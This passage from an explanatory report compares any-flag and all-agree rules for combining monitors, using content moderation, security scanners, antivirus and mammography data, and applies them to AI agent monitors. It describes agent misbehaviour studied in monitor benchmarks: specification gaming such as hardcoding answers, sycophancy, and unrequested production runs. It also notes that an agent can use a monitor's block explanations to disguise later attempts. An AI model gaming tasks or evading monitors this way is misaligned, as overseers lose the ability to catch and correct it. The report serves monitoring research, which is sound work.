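| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
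| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how samples were labeled |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's explanation for the second quarter of 2025 is the best evidence that reducing mistakes had a downside, because Meta attributes the rise to that effort and says it took further steps to counter the rise. The threefold rise over the whole period is harder to interpret. The labeling changed partway through, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company's next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models both remove posts and label the sample, the estimate will also miss any violation that they all fail to recognize.

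The prevalence of bullying on Facebook changed less. It rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again in the third quarter, largely because of the labeling changes, and neither of the two later reports lists it among the notable changes. But according to Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* page, the measure includes only cases a person can recognize without deeper context. The excluded cases are probably the hardest for classifiers.

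The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell in 2026, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits the language models it deployed to close gaps in enforcement. Global precision stayed around 91%, so better monitors may have reduced misses without a noticeable increase in false alarms.

### The rule and the policy changed together

In January 2025, Meta changed its combination rule and also began to rely more on user reports, instead of searching for posts itself, to find less serious violations. The review queue uses an any-flag rule, so a post enters it if any monitor flags the post. For less serious violations, that rule now has one fewer monitor. Meta can therefore miss more of these violations even if reviewers apply the same standard to the posts they see.

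Meta also changed what counts as a violation. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organization, argues that Meta's prevalence figures may therefore not reflect what is happening on the platforms. A post that the old hate speech policy banned and the new one allows no longer counts as a miss, even though nobody removed it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and after the change. It used language models to label the comments, with an accuracy of about 79% in manual checks. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to ASIS International (2026). But Meta had also begun recommending political content more actively, and the total number of comments in the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, as Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation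 and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) reports. Dividing by that total gives a different picture:

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 100,000 comments before | Per 100,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 314 | At least 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

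Threats and hate became about 1.7 times as common per comment, while bullying did not become more common. The larger totals still matter to the people who receive the abuse, but much of the increase in abuse came from there being more comments. The rest could reflect weaker enforcement, the new policy or angrier politics. Meta questioned the study's conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable through 2025.

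Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million over the same two periods, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, too little to make up for most of the drop. These figures don't include how many posts a second opinion saved from removal, or how many of those were harmful, so we can't tell from the Meta case how much the move toward all-agree changed either type of error.

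### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the second half of 2025, the first period with a common reporting template.

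Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, both flags and clearances, that are correct. Together with precision and recall, it reveals something that the figures don't state directly: what share of the items in the measurement broke the rules. If that share is *b*, recall is *r* and precision is *p*, then:

1 − accuracy = *b* × [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*]

The first term in the brackets counts misses, and the second counts false alarms. The last column below comes from solving this equation for *b*.

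| Platform | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 86% | 0.15% | 98.9% | 1% |
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 100% | Under about 1% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 100% | Under about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 99% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 92% | About 74% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 75% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% | 96% |
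| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 84% | No possible value |

YouTube's figures show that accuracy is a poor measure of a moderation system when violations are rare. Its system caught about one in every 700 violating items, yet it was 98.9% accurate, which is the same accuracy as a system that never flagged anything.

The recall figures are not comparable either. TikTok's 93.8% appears to come from a set in which nearly every item broke the rules. Measuring mostly items that someone had already flagged would produce such a set and inflate recall. Facebook's 52% seems to come from a sample closer to ordinary posts, where violations are rare. Its lower recall may therefore reflect a harder test rather than a worse classifier.

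Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, because 94% precision and 95% recall would mean accuracy of at least 88%, even after allowing for rounding. The company may have averaged across countries or measured each figure differently.

A change in how accuracy is defined can affect the reported figure more than a change in the moderation system. TikTok (2025) reported moderation accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 and 91.8% for the second half under the common template. The quality of these figures matters because TikTok relies heavily on software. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026).

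Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the public database in which platforms must record individual decisions. Snapchat reported 19.8 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contained only 0.69 million. X recorded that it made almost all its decisions without automation and usually on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

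### Why the visible errors favor agreement

A user whose post is removed by mistake usually finds out and can appeal, but when a platform leaves up a harmful post, there may be nobody to complain. Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These reversals are false alarms, since the decisions were against users' content or accounts.

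Suppose a million posts include 1,000 that break the rules. Two classifiers each catch 80% of those and flag 0.1% of the others. Their misses have a correlation of 0.4, and so do their false flags. When a harmless post is removed, the user appeals 10% of the time, and every such appeal succeeds.

| | Any-flag | All-agree |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 896 | 704 |
| Violating posts missed | 104 | 296 |
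| Harmless posts removed | 1,598 | 400 |
| Precision | 36% | 64% |
| Successful appeals | 160 | 40 |

A platform that switched to all-agree could truthfully report that successful appeals had fallen by 75% and precision had nearly doubled, but readers couldn't tell from either figure that misses had almost tripled.

Precision doesn't measure how many violations a platform missed, even when the platform measures it carefully. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples posts it acted on and checks whether they broke the rules. Sometimes two people label a post and a third settles any disagreement, which is a 2-of-3 rule. More careful labeling improves the estimate of false alarms, but the sample contains no posts that Meta left alone.

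Complaints about posts that stayed up reveal some misses. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes under the DSA, accepts such complaints as well as appeals against removals. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, the center disagreed with the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 removals it reviewed and in 63% of the more than 2,100 decisions to leave a post up. For posts that users had reported as hate speech, it disagreed in 70% of cases.

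People choose which decisions to dispute, so these percentages are not error rates for the platforms as a whole. They also exclude cases in which the platform supplied no content and the center ruled for the user by default. They do show many misses among posts that somebody had already reported. Finding misses among unreported posts requires a random sample of all content, such as the one Meta uses to estimate prevalence.

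### What carries over to AI agents

Developers of agent monitors can require stronger evidence for more severe responses, as platforms do. The platforms' precision figures are harder to apply to agents, because harmful agent actions may be much rarer than harmful posts. A moderation system with 91% precision at a base rate of 1 in 200 would have only 17% precision at 1 in 10,000, even with the same error rates. Agent developers might therefore need a second check before a response that a platform could base on one classifier.

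An agent's actions are often harder to reverse than a platform's moderation mistakes, which favors an any-flag rule for agents. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake and take down one it missed, although some people will have seen it. It can also wait for users to report a post. An agent's monitor has to decide before the command runs, without user reports, and a deleted database with no backup can't be recovered. When Meta scaled back its automated searches for less severe violations, it kept them for illegal and severe ones. The equivalent for agents would be to let one flag stop an irreversible action and require more agreement before interrupting one that is easy to undo.

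Adversaries on platforms also learn from moderation decisions. YouTube emails uploaders the decision on a video and the policy it broke, and the DSA requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict content. This helps honest users correct mistakes, but it lets a spammer change one feature at a time until a post stays up.

Coding agents get similar feedback when a monitor explains why it blocked an action, and an agent trying to evade its monitors can use the explanation to disguise its next attempt. A developer can limit this more freely than a platform can, by giving a less specific reason after repeated blocks or by ending the session.

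## Tests that compare the rules on the same cases

Researchers comparing any-flag and all-agree fairly would run the same monitors on the same labeled cases, reset the thresholds for each rule, and report both misses and false alarms. Large tests of AI agent monitors have not done all of this. Studies in computer security and medicine compare combination rules more directly, but they usually keep the thresholds fixed.

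### Agent monitors tested one at a time

In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of solutions, one with misbehavior and one without. The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehavior. Safety violations include insecure code. Sycophancy means dropping a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in the task, for example by hardcoding the expected answers.

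Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The results for four of the models, asked for a plain yes or no, show how much their strengths differ:

| Monitor | Safety violations missed | Sycophancy missed | Specification gaming missed | False alarms, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
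| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 39% |

Yang and colleagues did not combine monitors, but their single-monitor results put bounds on a pair's error rates. Under all-agree, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 would miss at least 49% of safety violations, although DeepSeek-V3 alone misses 1%. Under any-flag, they would miss at most 1% but would flag at least 47% of the harmless counterparts, which is DeepSeek-V3's false-alarm rate in that category.

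These false-alarm rates are too high for developers to block flagged actions. They would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because each harmless solution in the benchmark answers the same task as a harmful one, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

The monitors had no numerical thresholds to adjust, but the researchers varied the instructions. When they asked for quoted evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7% and its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Qwen3-14B improved on both measures, so rewording the instructions can sometimes reduce misses without raising false alarms.

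Training produced specialized monitors. After the researchers trained a small model on insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to 0%, with a 3% false-alarm rate, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. It could be useful on an any-flag panel, but under an all-agree rule it would block most of the other monitors' correct flags of gaming.

The benchmark results don't include how often two monitors missed the same item. Nor did anyone rewrite the solutions to fool a particular monitor.

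### When the same score means different things

Monitors that give scores can disagree about severity even when they notice the same problem. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 records of coding sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). The researchers had inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unwanted deletions into real sessions.

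Two of their examples show what happens when several models share a threshold. In the first, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing real data. In the second, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The last column is the average of the three models' scores.

| Incident | Reference score | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average |
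|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested production run | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Public token saved | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3.7 |

With a threshold of 7 for every model, any-flag raises an alert on both incidents, while all-agree raises no alerts. GPT-5.5 gives both incidents the same score, so no threshold on its score alone can separate them. Averaging the models' scores and applying a threshold of 5 separates them, as does any-flag with a threshold of 8 for GPT-5.5 and 5 for the other two models.

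Apollo picked these examples to illustrate disagreement, and the gains across the whole dataset were smaller. The best single model's ranking of the sessions correlated at 0.90 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.92 for the best average of three models. The average error fell from 0.90 points for the best single model to 0.82 for the best trio. Apollo chose the best combinations using the same data it measured them on, so even these gains may be overstated.

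Separate thresholds can correct a model that is always too harsh or too lenient. They work less well for a model that overrates minor incidents and underrates serious ones, a pattern Apollo also warns about. Averaging different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because repetition cancels the model's random variation but not its consistent bias.

Errors were strongly correlated within some model families, with correlations of 0.78 for Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At 0.78, two models count as only about 1.1 independent ones under the effective-votes formula. All the best combinations used models from different companies. These results favor mixing companies more than those from Kohli's panel did, perhaps because Apollo averaged severity scores instead of counting votes.

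Models also produced the reference scores, although they were given the inserted failure. The researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand, but a model could still do well if it had the same biases as the reference models. Apollo did not set alert thresholds or compare voting rules. The inserted failures were meant to look realistic, whereas Apollo designed the attacks in its test of auto mode to find the classifier's weaknesses.

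*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* found that a few differently built monitors detected more than the same number of copies of one monitor. The paper is part of AI control research, which studies how to safely use AI systems that may be misaligned.

### Five scanners and one body of code

*Finding SQL Injection and Cross Site Scripting Vulnerabilities* (Algaith, Nunes and colleagues, 2018), a software security study, compares the rules directly and reports both error rates. It combined five programs that scan code for security flaws and ran them on plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites. The programs looked for SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands to a site's database through an input field, and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

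| Rule | SQL injection: recall | SQL injection: false alarms | Cross-site scripting: recall | Cross-site scripting: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner with the highest recall | 59% | 0.9% | 66% | 2.3% |
| Any-flag, five scanners | 91% | 2.4% | 99.8% | 3.0% |
| 3-of-5 | 9% | 0.2% | 15% | 0.2% |
| All-agree, five scanners | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |

Majority voting did badly because most of the scanners found few flaws. Three of the five caught fewer than a quarter of the SQL injection flaws. Even a 2-of-5 rule caught only 21% of these flaws and 43% of the cross-site scripting flaws, less than the best scanner alone.

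For cross-site scripting, any-flag found about 1,460 more vulnerable lines than the best scanner and added only about 140 false alarms. This ratio depends on how common vulnerable lines are, and they made up 18% of the lines in the test. If only 1 in 10,000 lines were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, any-flag would add about 200 false alarms for each extra vulnerable line it found.

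The two scanners with the highest recall, phpSAFE and RIPS, together missed 3.7% of the cross-site scripting flaws, compared with the 18% expected if their misses were independent. The published rates imply a correlation of about −0.6 between their misses and about 0.2 between their false alarms. This combination strongly favors the any-flag rule.

Part of that advantage may come from how the researchers built the list of flaws. They started with a public database and added flaws that at least one scanner reported and a person confirmed, so the list omits any flaw that was not in the database and that every scanner missed. If the plugins contained about 3,600 more flaws that neither phpSAFE nor RIPS reported, the two scanners' misses would be independent.

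The researchers kept each scanner's settings the same for every rule. The flaws in the plugins were ordinary programming mistakes that nobody had deliberately hidden from the scanners.

### Web attacks and a limited threshold test

*Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems* (Algaith, Elia and colleagues, 2017) compared any-flag with all-agree for every pair among nine setups of four products that detect SQL injection attacks as they happen. The products protected three web applications. *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth* (Algaith, 2019) extended the comparison to larger groups.

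GreenSQL checks the commands that reach the database, while Snort, run here with custom rules, checks network traffic. Neither of these two detectors raised a false alarm on any of the 222 harmless requests.

| Application | GreenSQL recall | Snort recall | Any-flag recall | All-agree recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyReferences | 12% | 59% | 65% | 6% |
| phpBB | 63% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| TikiWiki | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

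On phpBB and TikiWiki, one detector caught every attack on each application, and the other caught no additional ones. But the best detector differed between the two, so an organization that chose a single detector from one test could have chosen badly for its next application, a risk that the any-flag pair avoided.

Adding all the other setups, for a total of nine, gave poor results under all three rules. Any-flag caught 97% to 100% of attacks but flagged 38% to 63% of harmless requests. A majority rule raised no false alarms but caught only 7% to 26% of attacks. All-agree caught no attacks on any application because it requires every setup to flag a request, and Snort with its standard rules never detected an attack.

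Five of the setups were the same product, an anomaly detector called ACD, with different thresholds, so Algaith's counts allow a limited comparison in which the threshold is reset for each rule. If an organization pairs ACD with Snort and accepts no false alarms on the test requests, it must choose a strict ACD threshold under any-flag. It can use the most sensitive threshold under all-agree because Snort doesn't flag the harmless requests that ACD flags.

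| Application | Snort alone | Any-flag with strict ACD | All-agree with sensitive ACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyReferences | 59% | 79% | 51% |
| phpBB | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| TikiWiki | 50% | 59% | 25% |

Any-flag matches or beats all-agree on every application, whereas all-agree did better in the earlier example with two normally distributed scores and a low false-alarm rate. In that example, both monitors' thresholds could be lowered. Here, Snort's rules are fixed and Snort raised no false alarms, so requiring ACD to agree can only cause missed attacks. The test has only 45 to 97 harmless requests per application, so an underlying false-alarm rate of 3% could have gone unnoticed.

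Combining different versions of ACD added little. When the most sensitive version was paired with one whose threshold was ten times higher, any-flag gave the same results as the sensitive version alone, and all-agree gave the same results as the stricter version alone. Their errors overlapped as much as their error rates allowed. By contrast, 35% of the attacks on MyReferences were missed by both GreenSQL and Snort, close to the 36% expected if their errors were independent.

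The results also depended on what the detectors could read. ACD and another product, Scalp, read the web server's log, which records malicious text sent by only one of the two common methods browsers use to send data. Combining them could not reveal attacks sent by the other method.

The program that produced the attacks did not adjust them in response to the detectors. In further work, Algaith chose, for each pattern of votes, the response that minimized the total loss from misses and false alarms. This reduced losses considerably compared with the any-flag, majority and all-agree rules. The result fits the theory of weighing votes.

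### Antivirus engines against real malware

Antivirus studies test much larger panels. For *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (2013), Cukier, Gashi and colleagues collected 922 malware samples on decoy computers in August 2012. They repeatedly sent the samples to VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, and combined the 35 engines that missed less than 10% of submissions.

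No engine caught everything, although the best missed only about 1 submission in 20,000. Requiring more than one flag meant that panels needed more engines to avoid missing malware. For 90% of possible panels to catch everything, they needed about 15 engines under any-flag, 21 if two flags were required, and 24 if three were required.

*Diversity for Security*, an earlier study by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, used 1,599 samples from 2008. About a quarter of any-flag pairs and over half of any-flag trios caught every sample. In the 2012 data, those shares fell to under 12% for pairs and under 24% for trios. A developer who measures the benefit of a second monitor should therefore expect it to change as attacks change.

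The engines missed the same malware much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Each of the 35 engines missed less than 1.3% of submissions, yet Cukier and colleagues report that up to 31 missed the same sample. They also report that over a third of 27-engine panels caught everything by majority vote. These two results are hard to reconcile, because 31 misses would leave only four engines to flag that sample. VirusTotal did not always return every engine's verdict, which may explain the discrepancy.

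Some engines also stopped detecting malware they had previously caught, including one that did so for 139 samples. The vendor may have removed a detection rule because it caused false alarms. Such lapses reduce detection much more under all-agree than under any-flag.

The samples came from real attackers, who had reasons to evade antivirus software, but the researchers did not let anyone adapt malware to a particular panel. They used the same engine settings for every rule and did not measure false alarms.

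In *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015), only 11 of the presumed harmless programs checked with up to 59 engines drew flags from more than five. Requiring six flags would have left at most 11 false alarms, and fewer if some of those programs were really malicious. This study and Cukier's used different files and engines, so their results can't be combined to give both error rates for one rule.

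### Two readers for one mammogram

In many breast-screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either can recall a woman for further tests, the program uses the any-flag rule, so a second reader can only add recalls. Other programs settle disagreements by discussion (consensus) or by asking a third reader (arbitration).

Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography*, pooled 17 studies that compared one reader with two. Overall, a second reader increased both cancer detection and recalls. With arbitration, the odds of detecting a cancer rose by between 2% and 15%, while the odds of a recall fell by 4% to 8% because the arbiter rejected more recalls as unnecessary than the second reader added.

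*Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Screening Mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists and an AI system examined mammograms from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

| Readers whose flags could start a discussion | Cancers found |
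|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

When AI replaced one of the two radiologists, the readers found 11 more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women. All three readers together found the most cancers, with slightly more recalls than the two radiologists. The discussion made any-flag practical at the first stage, because a single flag took some of the radiologists' time but did not automatically send a woman for more tests.

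The AI's threshold stayed the same in every combination. Of the 269 cancers, the AI and at least one radiologist flagged 227, only the radiologists flagged 23, and only the AI flagged 19. These figures don't measure the full correlation between the AI's misses and the radiologists' misses, because a cancer that nobody flagged would not be among the 269.

Newer trials also changed how much reading the radiologists did. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. The trial randomized more than 105,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025). In the German PRAIM study (Eisemann et al., 2025), radiologists chose whether to use AI. The software marked some scans as normal and warned radiologists when they cleared a scan it had rated highly suspicious.

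| Study and method | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI, with AI | 6.4 | 2.1% |
| MASAI, two radiologists | 5.0 | 1.9% |
| PRAIM, with AI | 6.7 | 3.7% |
| PRAIM, without AI | 5.7 | 3.8% |

Cancers that appear between screening rounds give some indication of how many cancers screening missed. In MASAI, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the difference was too small to establish that AI reduced them. The higher detection rate at screening therefore may not mean an equal reduction in missed cancers.

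MASAI is stronger evidence than PRAIM because it assigned women at random. But both studies changed what radiologists saw as well as how their judgments were combined, so neither isolates the effect of the combination rule. Tumors also don't adapt to the readers, so the results are less informative about monitors that face attackers.

### Agreement as a guide to attention

A panel's votes can also help a person decide how closely to check a case. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for software that detects brain bleeds on scans. Five other models examine the same scan, and the system counts how many agree with the software. Depending on how many agree, a radiologist can accept the result with more confidence, look more closely, or seek a second opinion.

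*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* tested this on nearly 3,000 scans and proposed choosing the agreement cutoffs from the main model's accuracy at each level of agreement. It did not reset the submodels' thresholds to compare any-flag with all-agree.

The models usually all agreed when a scan clearly did or did not show a bleed. Partial agreement was more common when a bleed was subtle or something else looked like one. The monitor tended to err on scans that are also hard for radiologists, so a second look may not fix every error. If all five submodels repeat the main model's mistake, the radiologist may become more confident in a wrong answer. The test did not include attempts to evade detection.

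Warnings were most useful when the main model's result was positive for a bleed. In those cases, their benefits outweighed the false alarms at every prevalence the researchers considered. When the result was negative, warnings helped modestly if bleeds were common. If bleeds were rare, nearly all the negative results were already correct, and the burden of extra checks often outweighed the benefit.
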